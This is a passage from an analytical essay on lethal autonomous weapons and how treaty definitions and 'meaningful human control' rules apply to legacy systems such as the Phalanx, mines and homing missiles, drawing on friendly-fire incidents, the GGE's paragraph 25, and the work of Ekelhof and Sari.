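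The captain decided to fire, and the navy's investigation judged that decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists as causes too little joint training, poor cohesion among the ships, and a crew that did not challenge the captain forcefully enough.

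Equipment problems also contributed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes weeks of trouble with the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft and with Link 16, the data network that lets ships and jets share what they see. The crew wrongly believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. Because the systems were not working, the two jets appeared on the crew's screens as unknown, although The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have identified them as friendly. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the watch officer responsible gave no order to hold or cease fire. Both missiles were already in the air by then, but the delay risked a third shot, and the crew had targeted another jet.

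Two later incidents are not yet good evidence about how people supervise automatic defences. U.S. Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American jets in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Later reporting, summarised in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, suggests that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot them down, but the command has not confirmed this. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American F-16 went down on 4 December 2026 after another American aircraft targeted it by mistake.

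### Testing the claim that the standard has fallen

In most of these shootings, a person gave the order.

| Aircraft or ship hit | Who or what fired | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Captain's order | Crew misread a correct display |
| *Missouri*, 1991 | Gun in automatic mode | Radar locked on to chaff |
| A-6, 1996 | Gunnery officer's order | Officer fired too early |
| Tornado, 2003 | Crew launched | Software misclassified the jet |
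| F/A-18, 2003 | Probably the system, in automatic mode | Software misclassified the jet |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Unclear | Crew lacked air traffic data |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Probably the operator | Unit took the airliner for a cruise missile |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Captain's decision | Crew took friendly jets for missiles |

Bode and Watts think the Tor-M1 was in manual mode in 2020, because an airliner flies too differently to match the software's profile of a cruise missile. Only the *Missouri* case is clearly an automatic engagement. The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is probably another, because the army was using Patriot in automatic mode.

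The table is consistent with Bode and Watts's argument that a person may give the order to fire and still have little control, and the Tornado case supports that argument well. The crew that fired approved a specific target at the moment of attack, as the strict reading requires, but had no good way to check the classification they were approving. Some of the *Gettysburg*'s errors follow the same pattern, because its crew trusted identification equipment that had been failing for weeks.

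The other cases fit less well. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread information that the machine displayed correctly, although the change of track number made the mistake easier. The frigate *Sides* had no Aegis but was receiving the same radar data through a link, and its captain did not fire. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* recounts that specialists on the *Sides* identified the airliner's civilian code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* launched. Aegis may have overwhelmed its crew with data, but the case study also portrays the *Vincennes*'s captain as unusually aggressive, and a cautious captain with the same system might have waited. In eastern Ukraine, the crew of the Buk had too little help from machines, since the missing vehicles would have given them a better picture of the sky.

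It is also hard to show that control has declined over time, because that requires an earlier period when people did better. Bode and Watts suggest the Second World War, when gunners tracked aircraft by hand. Those gunners controlled each shot, but they often chose the wrong target. On the night of 11 July 1943, Allied gunners on and around Sicily shot down 23 American transport planes carrying American paratroopers. As on the *Gettysburg*, fear and missing information contributed to the mistake. The gunners were nervous after earlier German air raids, and many had not heard that friendly aircraft were coming.

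The incidents do support the narrower conclusion that an operator's presence, or even approval of each target, is weak evidence that anyone has checked what the weapon is about to hit. This counts against the strict reading as well as the loose one, since a rule that requires only approval could have permitted the attack on Iran Air 655. The deadliest errors came from missiles that can reach airliners many kilometres away. The short-range guns had less human supervision during an engagement but did far less harm, mainly because few aircraft with people on board come close enough and fly directly at the ship.

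Armed forces have responded to these failures. After 1988 the US Navy spent seven years studying how crews make decisions under stress, and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. After the 2003 shootings, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from the air force's controllers before each engagement. Bode and Watts regard such changes as tactical adjustments that left the reduced human role in place. Hawley complained that the Patriot rule went too far. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so in his words the rule "took Patriot out of the fight". Crews often have more time to decide whether to fire at an aircraft, and both of the jets that Patriot destroyed were friendly.

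## Exempting old weapons by definition

A drafter can keep the Phalanx from violating a strict control rule by defining "autonomous weapon" to exclude it. If the definition also excluded homing missiles and mines, the dilemma would disappear, because the rule could then require a human decision for every strike by the remaining weapons. The definition might do this by separating automatic weapons from autonomous ones, existing technology from new, defensive or anti-equipment weapons from the rest, or weapons sent against a chosen target from those sent against a class of targets.

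A definition that exempts old weapons may also exempt the new ones that negotiators want to control. A hypothetical drone, for example, circles over a town for an hour, compares what its camera sees with stored images of army trucks, and dives into the first match. A sound definition has to cover this drone, and a software update should not be enough to exempt it.

### Automatic or autonomous

Some governments have used "autonomous" only for machines that reason in some sense, and treated the rest as automatic. According to Sari, Britain told the GGE in 2018 that the Phalanx can detect a target from parameters its controller has set, but cannot both detect and select one through its own reasoning. China used an even narrower definition in its position paper that year, describing a lethal autonomous weapon as one that nobody could stop once it had started, and that could learn to do more than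 people expected.

Definitions like these exempt every older weapon, but they also exempt the truck-hunting drone. Its image software follows a rule, like the Phalanx's computer, although engineers produced the rule by training the software on photographs rather than writing it themselves. After training, the same picture always gives the same result. The drone doesn't reason about whether trucks are worth attacking, and armed forces have little reason to want one that does. Sari reports a common assumption that autonomous weapons match what they detect against a target profile that people set, and do not define their own targets. A definition that requires more than this kind of matching covers almost no weapon that anyone is likely to build.

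Crootof sets the threshold lower, at whether a weapon processes information, so her definition covers both the drone and the Phalanx and exempts only the simplest mines. Unfortunately, it exempts the contact mine but covers the CAPTOR torpedo mine, which is better at telling targets apart. A manufacturer could avoid the definition by removing the processor, which would make the weapon less discriminating.

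### Existing or new

The GGE's official subject is "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", and a government could argue that a gun from 1980 is not an emerging technology. A treaty might make this explicit by exempting any weapon in service before a certain date. All three families would then be exempt, including mines, whatever harm they do.

It is hard to decide when upgrades have turned an old weapon into a new one. The Phalanx went into production in 1978, but its ability to fire at boats and helicopters came later. An exemption tied to the weapon's name would let a navy install almost any target-recognition software without losing the exemption, while one tied to the exact software version would end with the first bug fix.

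The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), advises states to review any change to an existing weapon that significantly affects how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. As a compromise, a treaty could exempt an old weapon until it undergoes such a change. But usually only the owner can inspect the software, so other governments would have to trust the owner's judgement of whether a change is significant.

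A cut-off date would also treat identical weapons differently. A navy that bought a close-in gun in 1995 could leave it in automatic mode, while a navy that bought the same gun in 2030 would need an operator to approve each shot, even though its sailors faced the same missiles. Governments without large arsenals would have good reason to reject the rule, and under the CCW any one of them could block it.

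### Defensive weapons and equipment as targets

An exemption for defensive weapons would cover close-in guns, the Trophy system on tanks and most air defences. It would probably not cover the Harpoon or the Harpy. Mines could count as defensive or offensive, since Poland wants them to defend its border but an army can also scatter them behind enemy lines. The truck-hunting drone might qualify if its owner had a base near the town and called the flights perimeter defence.

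IHL gives little support to a distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. As the ICRC points out, the law defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence", so an operator firing to protect a ship has the same duties towards civilians as one firing to sink an enemy vessel.

Exempting weapons that target only equipment is less precise than it sounds, because equipment such as tanks, patrol boats and airliners often has people inside. Incoming missiles are unusual because they never have anyone on board. A new target profile can therefore let a gun that fired only at missiles fire at occupied vehicles, while it is still classed as an anti-equipment weapon.

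Delegates in Geneva contested this line by arguing about the word "lethal". A May 2025 draft defined it as the capacity to cause death to a person, and Sari records that the chair dropped the definition in September. The December draft instead provided that a weapon remains covered even if it can be used without killing, for example to destroy objects. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate in the group's final session, shows South Korea proposing to add lethal force to the opening sentence of the definition. Panama objected that IHL also protects civilians from injury and protects civilian objects. Under the December wording, the Phalanx would not be exempt merely because the missiles it shoots down carry no people.

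### What the American directive exempts

Directive 3000.09 combines several of these distinctions. It does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. A separate American policy covers mines.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the weapons enter service. It waives this approval for operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks that arrive very quickly or in large numbers, provided they select only equipment as targets. The Phalanx and Trophy fit this description in their main role. They still need legal review and realistic testing, and their designs must still meet the directive's human control standard by allowing appropriate human judgment.

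The January 2023 revision extended the waiver to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This weakens the justification for the waiver, because a destroyer's crew may die if its gun waits for an operator, while the same delay on an uncrewed boat risks only the boat. Sari still cited the 2023 text in August 2026.

Weapons that the directive calls semi-autonomous do not need the senior approval either. The definition, which Sari quotes, covers a weapon "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It depends on intention, whereas the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do. A missile can therefore meet both definitions, which is the loophole that Gubrud complained about. For example, an anti-ship missile might be able to search for any ship in an area, while its navy intends to fire it only at ships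 that a crew has already found.

The directive anticipates software updates. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or setting make it substantially different. But the department that wants the change also judges whether it is substantial.

### A chosen target or a class of targets

The distinction between a chosen target and a class of targets has influenced the GGE's text the most. Sari uses it to sort weapons by how much of the choice people leave to the machine. At one extreme is a weapon that would do the whole job of a targeting staff, from finding candidates to checking that an attack is lawful. Sari thinks this is unrealistic for now, because a weapon cannot carry enough computing power or judge how far to trust its sources. At the other extreme are weapons sent against a target that people have already picked. A HARM fired at a known radar, for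 example, refines its aim but does not select the target.

Between these extremes, people choose a category of target and the weapon finds individual targets within it. Sari's main example is the Harpy. The truck-hunting drone works in the same way, so this definition covers it too.

The United States defended the line in *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a working paper of September 2025 that Sari quotes. It argued that an operator firing a missile that locks on after launch "generally" does so when they expect it to find the intended target, and concluded that the GGE should leave such weapons out of its definition. The argument about the operator's expectation is fair for a shot at a lone warship in empty water but less convincing in a busy shipping lane. The American pilot whose Harpoon hit the *Jagvivek* presumably also expected it to find the intended target,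 the hulk.

The exemption covers most fire-and-forget missiles but not the Harpy, mines or the Phalanx in automatic mode. These weapons would still violate a strict rule, so the exemption solves at most a third of the critic's problem.

It also has a gap, because an operator can choose a specific target that the weapon cannot tell apart from others. Suppose an operator photographs one army truck and sends the drone to find it. If there are 20 trucks of that model in the town, and the drone cannot tell them apart and meets them in random order, it will hit the chosen one only one time in 20. Its software is the same as when it hunted for any truck. Sari accepts a similar point about missiles. If a crew widens the search so that the seeker may take any member of a class, the missile moves into the Harpy's group. On some missiles the crew could do that by changing a setting, without a software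 update.

### How paragraph 25 took shape

For years the GGE had argued mainly about which verbs should define an autonomous weapon. In 2019 it agreed on a conclusion that referred to autonomy in the identification, selection "or" engagement of a target, which suggested that one of these functions was enough. Later drafts listed different functions, and the May 2025 text required only that a weapon could "select and engage". Some delegations wanted "identify" back as a separate step. Others feared that a longer list would make it easier for a weapon to fall outside the definition, for instance because people had done part of the identifying.

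The December 2025 draft returned to three verbs, defining a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target". It added that a weapon is not excluded from the definition just because an operator sets the parameters of its targets. The draft also allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" without naming any, so a government could accept the definition and hope to exempt its own weapons later.

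In March 2026 some delegations warned that the draft definition covered fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armed forces can use lawfully. On 5 March the text gained a second sentence excluding a weapon when the people responsible for an attack choose the specific target. By 5 June the exclusion covered "the specific target or group of targets". The definition then became paragraph 25 of the draft final report.

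The phrase "group of targets" was a problem because it could mean every tank in a valley. In August the chair suggested "specific group of targets". Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets", which the ICRC had also supported. Bangladesh said the chair's phrase might let a weapon pick individual targets from a broad category, while the alternative made clear that a person had determined each target. Spain and South Korea thought one "specific" was enough.

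Ireland and Brazil had a different concern about the same sentence. Ireland argued that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. Brazil wanted to tie the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. The operator's assessment also becomes less reliable when an anti-ship missile's target moves during the flight.

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair kept paragraph 25 out of the group's discussion on 3 September because it might still change. The next day he put a text on the screen and recorded how the group understood it. That night the group adopted its final report, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

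### The chair's understanding, applied

According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, whether paragraph 25 covers a system depends on what it "is capable of" doing, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The chair noted that the group had considered proposals based on purpose or function and had not adopted them. Ireland had opposed such wording as another loophole. It would have let a manufacturer take a weapon outside the definition by describing it as a defensive gun or a surveillance drone.

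Second, a "specific group of targets" means a group determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as, in the chair's example, a particular formation they had identified. If they set only a category and the system determines which objects in it to strike, the exclusion does not apply. The chair thus kept his own word order but gave Bangladesh most of what it wanted. No delegation objected when he invited comments, although a recorded understanding carries less weight than words in the text, and neither is binding law.

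The two points conflict because a weapon's capability stays the same from one shot to the next, but whether somebody has determined a specific target depends on the shot. The table shows how much the result depends on which point prevails.

| Weapon and use | If the exclusion depends on each use | If capability alone decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harpoon fired at one tracked warship | Outside the definition | Inside |
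| Harpoon sent to find any warship in an area | Inside | Inside |
| Phalanx with an operator approving each target | Outside | Inside |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Inside | Inside |
| Sea mine that compares ships with stored signatures | Inside | Inside |
| Mine with a simple pressure plate | Unclear | Unclear |

The reading in the middle column is more plausible. Nearly any seeker that can find a chosen ship can also lock on to a different one, so if capability alone decided the matter, the exclusion would exempt almost nothing. Lawyers generally prefer an interpretation that gives every sentence some effect. On that reading, paragraph 25 exempts certain uses of a weapon, not the weapon itself, so whether a Harpoon falls inside the definition depends on how it is used.

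That works for rules about attacks but not for rules about design. No crew has picked a target while a missile is still in development, so nothing can trigger the exclusion. A state that reviews weapons during development, as the December draft advises, would have to treat every missile with the capability as covered. The same applies to a software update that adds a search mode, because the weapon gains the capability as soon as the update is installed, even if the air force promises to use the old mode.

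On either reading, the Phalanx in automatic mode is a lethal autonomous weapon, even though its purpose is defensive. Its crew chooses a category of target, fast objects closing on the ship, and the gun selects which object to fire at. The Phalanx would not be banned just for meeting the definition, because the December draft prohibited only autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It allowed others under "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

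Governments that own such guns can therefore protect them by interpreting the control requirement generously, as Türkiye did on 4 September. Its delegate said that the report did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that one of its provisions left room for autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. This reading would allow the guns' automatic mode, but it also comes close to allowing the truck-hunting drone, since the person who releases the drone authorises its limits beforehand too.

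### Does a mine select its target?

The table lists the pressure mine as unclear because experts disagree about whether it selects anything. The ICRC counts it as an autonomous weapon, though an "unsophisticated" one, because a sensor reading triggers the strike. Sari disagrees, arguing that to select is to choose between alternatives by some criterion. On this view, mines "merely react" to whatever sets them off, since they typically apply no discriminating criteria and make no comparison.

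Sari's distinction fits everyday language better, but it is hard to apply consistently. An anti-vehicle mine has a criterion, since it reacts to a truck but usually not to a person. It doesn't compare two trucks and pick the better one, but neither does a Harpy that attacks the first matching radar. The Harpy searches an area and has a library of signals, whereas the mine waits and has a single threshold. Modern sea mines also wait, but they compare each ship with stored signatures. Under Sari's test, they would probably count as selecting targets, so the test would treat some mines differently from others.

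The ICRC's broader definition has the practical advantage of grouping weapons by what matters to a bystander. Whether a mine or a Harpy hits a truck, nobody decided to strike that particular truck. The disadvantage is that the same term then covers a mine with a spring-loaded steel plate and a drone with a trained image classifier, and a rule written for one may suit the other badly.

The American working paper avoids the argument about selection. It notes that the GGE has not focused on landmines and that Amended Protocol II already gives them a sound legal framework. Sari reports a widespread view in the GGE that mines fall outside the definition. It is reasonable not to regulate the same weapon twice, but neither the protocol nor the 1907 convention covers influence mines at sea, so exempting all mines would leave these without detailed treaty rules of their own.

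Exempting mines by name also gives manufacturers a reason to call more sophisticated weapons mines. Russia's PTKM-1R, an anti-tank mine, detects a vehicle by sound and then launches a small munition that searches for it from above. The truck-hunting drone's software could work just as well in a box beside a road, which could then be called a mine. If a definition excludes mines because they are simple, the exclusion should apply only to simple mines.

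Some governments have a further reason to keep mines out of the definition. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) calls paragraph 25 essential and urges states not to narrow it. The paper also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that strike on "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the Ottawa Convention. If mines count as autonomous weapons, a protocol containing that clause would ban anti-personnel mines again for every state that joined it. Poland and Finland have just left the Ottawa Convention and could hardly accept both the clause and the ICRC's definition.

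### Exempting by weight and number

The exemption in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions depends much less on words like "select". The treaty bans munitions that scatter smaller explosive submunitions over an area. Its definition excludes a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic means of deactivating itself. The BONUS and SMArt shells, which carry two submunitions each, meet these conditions, but the American CBU-105 bomb does not, as it releases 40 sensor-fuzed warheads.

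An inspector can check most of this by opening a shell, counting the submunitions and weighing one. A software update cannot change their number or weight. The features also address the harms that concerned the negotiators. A few heavy submunitions, each aimed at one object, spread less damage than hundreds of small ones, and the electronic safeguards leave fewer live explosives for civilians to find.

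However, the conditions do not require the single object to be a tank rather than a bus. New software could change the target profile from armoured vehicles to anything with a warm engine, and the shell would still be exempt. This gap is tolerable in a treaty about scattered explosives but would be serious in one about human control.

A similar clause for close-in guns might exempt a gun that sits on a crewed ship, has an effective range under two kilometres and fires only at objects closing faster than 150 metres per second. The Phalanx could pass, but a gun firing at boats or helicopters would fail because neither target moves that fast. Inspectors could verify the mount and the range from the hardware. However, the crew can change the minimum speed setting before a patrol, and few navies would let foreign inspectors examine the software of a ship's last defence.

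## Counting human decisions made before launch

A government that cannot exempt its old weapons from a control rule can argue that people already control them. Nobody approves the final strike of a Harpy, but before launch people choose the aims of the campaign, study the enemy, pick the weapon and decide where to send it. If these decisions all count as control, the loose reading of the rule requires more than a single decision to deploy, so the critic is wrong to call it empty.

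*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that the debate on autonomous weapons concentrates on the moment when someone uses a weapon. That moment comes near the end of a long process that armed forces call targeting. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher at VU University Amsterdam, developed this view from targeting courses, military exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

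### One planned air strike

Ekelhof's main example, from a post on the ICRC's blog, is a night attack on a military compound in which an F-16 with a pilot on board drops satellite-guided bombs through cloud and heavy rain. The table shows how the strike fits into the six phases of NATO's targeting process.

| Stage | Who acts | What they decide or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before planning | North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states | Whether to intervene, and which broad sets of targets to allow |
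| Phase 1 | Joint force commander, who runs the campaign | What the operation should achieve, and under what restrictions |
| Phase 2 | Intelligence staff and legal advisers, then the commander | Whether the compound is a lawful and useful target, and how urgent it is |
| Phase 3 | Weapons planners | Which bombs to use, how many, and how much civilian harm to expect |
| Phase 4 | Joint force commander | Final approval, and which force will carry out the strike |
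| Phase 5 | Air planners, then the pilot | The details of the flight, then the release of the bombs |
| Phase 6 | Assessment staff | Whether the strike worked and was lawful |

Much of the work happens in phase 2. Analysts can spend many months studying how the enemy's forces depend on one another. Other staff check the intelligence on each target, and lawyers check that an attack would be legal. Working groups review each target several times before a board presents it to the commander, who can approve, reject or suspend it.

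The pilot joins late and makes few decisions. The briefing includes a description of the compound, its coordinates, a weather forecast and an estimate of the harm to civilians. The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release them, and the pilot presses a switch. The bombs then steer themselves to the coordinates. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask for permission again during the flight. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis.

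An ordinary air strike might therefore fail a control standard based only on the operator. The pilot resembles Article 36's imagined operator, who presses a button whenever a light comes on, except that the pilot knows what the target is supposed to be. Ekelhof concludes that control is "distributed" among many people at different stages. She would ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions.

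### From a chosen compound to a class of targets

Her argument is convincing for the F-16. Several people examined this particular compound and a commander approved it, so the pilot could rely on their work. The planners of a Harpy mission may go through the same phases, but in phase 2 they approve hostile radars as a class, and in phase 5 the weapon finds and hits one that nobody has examined. The F-16 example shows that the person who controls a strike need not be the person who releases the weapon, but it doesn't show that approving a class of targets gives as much control as approving one target.

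Of the three types of legacy weapons, homing missiles fit the view best, because somebody has usually identified a particular ship or aircraft. Close-in guns fit it badly. Ekelhof leaves the Phalanx, Patriot and other self-defence systems out of her analysis because armed forces use no elaborate targeting process when they defend themselves. A ship's crew makes some decisions beforehand, such as choosing the gun's mode, but these are a poor substitute for months of analysis. A minefield may be carefully planned, but the planners' information becomes more dated the longer the mines stay in the ground.

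Old information is a danger in planned strikes too. Ekelhof gives the example of a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre. A week later the command centre may have moved and local people may have begun to return. Staff therefore have to keep updating the intelligence on a target after approving it, but updates cannot help once a weapon that accepts no further input is in the air.

The process can also be much less thorough than the table suggests. When a target appears unexpectedly, a pilot may know only which area to patrol and receive brief instructions in flight, sometimes without learning what kind of target it is. Ekelhof warns that NATO could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of the start of a war, partly because studying targets in a country it is at peace with is politically sensitive.

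Some early decisions may not remain fully human either. Project Maven, an American programme, began by automating the analysis of drone video. Human analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of that video. Software that chooses what analysts look at can influence which targets reach the approved list, even if a person approves each one. Counting approvals would then overstate how much people decided.

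### A weapon released for a month

Suppose a government sends a weapon to patrol a whole country for a month and destroy army trucks. Ministers approved the campaign, a commander set its objectives, lawyers accepted army trucks as a class of target, engineers tested the recognition software and an officer launched the weapon. People made decisions at every stage, as they did for the F-16, but by the third week nobody knows what the weapon is about to hit. If approving the campaign and the class of target is enough for human control, this patrol is under human control, and the critic is right that the standard is empty.

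Ekelhof warns that armed forces could lose an unacceptable amount of control if they adopt new technology carelessly. She thinks meaningful human control could still set the threshold for acceptable conduct, but she does not say where that threshold lies. Roorda (2015) offers a partial answer in *NATO's Targeting Process*, arguing that weapons may lawfully perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, if the state follows steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use the weapon "given the conditions ruling at the time". The officer who launches the patrol can meet this condition on the first day, but the patrol still meets it on the twentieth day only if "the time" means the time of launch.

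Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* looks for control even further from the strike. In its scenario, an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants, and the public asks only whether the operator had control. The article also asks about the designers and the campaign planner who authorised the weapon to strike in remote areas. An inquiry should do the same, since the planner may have made the worst mistake. But using this wider search to decide which weapons to allow could backfire. Every weapon has designers and someone who approved its use, so a standard that accepted control by any of these people would exclude almost nothing. Requiring adequate control by all of them, including the operator, would be stricter than looking at the operator alone.

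### How large is one attack?

Richard Moyes of Article 36 replies that humans must control each individual attack. His organisation has argued for making such control a legal requirement, as Amoroso and Tamburrini recount in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Moyes gave a legal reason in a 2016 paper that Sari quotes. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on attacks, places several duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which Moyes takes to mean human beings. He concludes that a person must apply legal judgement to an attack on "that specific military objective at that time", and that programming a machine to do so instead would be "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law".

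This reply rules out the month-long patrol only if the patrol counts as many attacks. The treaty doesn't say how large an attack can be, so a government could call the whole patrol a single attack and point out that a person judged it before launch. Suppose the weapon makes 40 strikes a day for 30 days, and a person makes one legal judgement for each attack. That means 1,200 judgements if each strike counts as an attack, but only one if the whole patrol does.

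| What counts as one attack | Number of attacks | Strikes covered by each judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The whole month | 1 | 1,200 |
| One day's strikes | 30 | 40 |
| Each strike | 1,200 | 1 |

Every row fits the phrase "human control over individual attacks". The first row is the loose reading, since one approval covers everything. The last row becomes the strict reading if the person has to judge each strike as it happens, and the Harpy and the automatic gun would then fail the standard along with the patrol. Article 36 wanted something in between, because it accepted in 2013 that one attack might include several targets.

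The size of an attack also affects proportionality. If a strike on one truck outside a clinic would kill ten civilians, the harm may well be excessive. The same ten deaths look small when weighed against the destruction of 1,200 trucks. According to the ICRC, states have long disagreed about this comparison, and some weigh the military advantage of an attack "as a whole" instead of its separate parts. That practice would become far more permissive if an attack could last a month.

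Moyes's standard therefore needs an upper limit on the size of an attack. One reasonable limit is the set of strikes that a person can judge on the same facts. A commander who has studied a column of tanks on a road can judge strikes on all of them together, but not strikes on tanks in different provinces over several weeks. A treaty could make this limit more exact by restricting the area and time of use.

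### When does the attack begin?

The ICRC counts each engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack, even if the weapon fires several times at once. Since it dates attacks from activation, as it does with mines, the patrol's 1,200 attacks would all begin at once, and the user would have to judge them all then. Counting this way makes it harder to hide an unlawful strike inside a lawful campaign. The user would not judge each strike separately, as Moyes seems to want, but the patrol would still fail because nobody could foresee a month of strikes across a country well enough to know that all of them would be lawful.

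The ICRC chose activation partly because it thinks only people may judge whether an attack is lawful. That reason will not persuade anyone who thinks a machine may make some of those judgements.

Other lawyers say an attack begins later. Sari lists views on which it begins when the weapon identifies a possible target, when it selects one, or when it releases force. A later start can make the rule stricter or looser, depending on whether a person must judge each attack as it begins. If so, and if an attack begins only when the weapon strikes, no weapon that finds its own targets can comply. If a machine may make that judgement, a later start leaves more for it to decide.

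### Sari's four parts of verification

Sari argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, which is part of the duty of precaution, concerns the actual person or object that the weapon will strike. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not show whether an object detected by a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

Judgments on the wars in the former Yugoslavia support him. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, judges looked for credible intelligence to support treating the specific target as military and found none. Asserting that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough. In *Dragomir Milošević*, appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful merely because of the zone in which they took place. Both cases concerned attacks that people directed themselves, so they don't settle what a machine may do,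 but they do count against the view that approving a zone is enough.

Sari divides verification into four parts. The attacker gathers information, assesses how reliable it is, and classifies the target under the law. The fourth part, individuation, means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one the earlier steps were about. In the F-16 strike, headquarters staff did the first three parts, and fixed coordinates were mostly enough for the fourth because the compound couldn't move. The table applies the four parts to two other weapons.

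| Part of verification | Missile fired at a known warship | Weapon searching for a class of army vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Mainly the crew, from radar and other reports | Staff study the area, and the weapon's sensor examines each vehicle |
| Assessing reliability | The crew judge how good and how recent the ship's position is | Staff set the required level of confidence, and software applies it |
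| Legal classification | People decide that this ship is a military objective | People decide that this class of vehicle is |
| Individuation | The crew pick the ship, and the seeker has to find the same one | The weapon confirms that this object belongs to the class |

The two views give much the same answer for the missile. The crew have already chosen the warship as their target, so they must verify it before they fire. If the seeker then locks on to a freighter, the crew have not necessarily broken the duty to verify, since it requires them to do everything feasible but not to guarantee the result. But they may have broken it if they relied on an old position for the warship and fired into a busy shipping lane.

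The ICRC demands that the user judge every possible strike in advance, which rules out some targets for the searching weapon. If the target is a type of troop carrier, and the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes too, activating the weapon would be an indiscriminate attack. Ordinary lorries that soldiers have taken over are an even worse target, because fleeing civilians may be driving similar ones.

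Sari replies that the user cannot finish verifying at activation, because there is not yet a particular vehicle to classify. He thinks the ICRC must therefore accept either that people have to do all the legal work before activation, or that a machine may do some of it. The first option would make every weapon that selects its own targets unlawful, which the ICRC does not believe. Sari accepts the second, provided that the machine does the work well enough to meet the legal duty. Where a person could feasibly verify the target with more confidence, other things being equal, the law requires that person's involvement.

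The ICRC could answer that if a user knows every vehicle in a sealed valley belongs to the enemy army, the user has in effect verified the target beforehand, whichever vehicle the weapon hits. This works only where the user can know that much. If farm lorries also use the valley, the user depends on software to reject them. If tests show that the software almost never confuses them with enemy vehicles, both the ICRC's view and Sari's might allow the attack, and the dispute would be about whether to call the software's work technical or legal. But if the user could not predict what the weapon would meet, and the weapon could check each vehicle well on the spot, Sari's view might permit a strike that the ICRC's would forbid.

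In principle, good enough software could therefore verify each target on the month-long patrol. Proportionality is a greater obstacle, because Sari thinks nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage until there is a specific target. He sees three options. The weapon could send its data to a person, which slows the attack. It could make the assessment itself, which he says machines cannot yet do adequately. Or it could break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful. Only the first option puts a person back into the decision about an individual strike. Sari's approach does not meet the main demand of people who want human control for its own sake, and not only as a means of obeying the law.

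An automatic gun defending a ship on the open sea does well on either view. Its possible targets are few enough for the crew to judge in advance, and the ship could be lost if the gun had to wait for a person to verify each missile. Mines do badly on Sari's account, although he doesn't draw that conclusion. A pressure plate registers only weight, so neither a person nor a machine checks what is about to set off the mine. Sari does not class mines as autonomous weapons, but the duty to verify applies whatever weapon an attacker uses. An army could say that it did everything feasible before it buried the mine, but that defence is weaker if it could have used a system like Spider, in which an operator decides whether to fire.

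### Türkiye's reading of the agreed text

On 4 September 2026, Türkiye denied that the GGE's report requires "constant direct human control", according to the United Nations transcript. It also said that the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards beyond IHL. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it said that provisions of the report containing the word "must" apply to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations.

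Türkiye's statement does not bind other states, but its position on constant control was not unusual. Sari records that the June draft said the need for human judgment and control does not imply constant direct control. The draft had therefore rejected the strict reading as a general rule before Türkiye spoke.

The same draft called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Sari notes that this could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment but may leave parts of it to a machine, or that a person must make the whole assessment, as the ICRC maintains. The phrase also leaves open how many strikes one assessment may cover, so a government could claim that a single assessment before launch was enough for the whole month.

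## Requiring predictable effects

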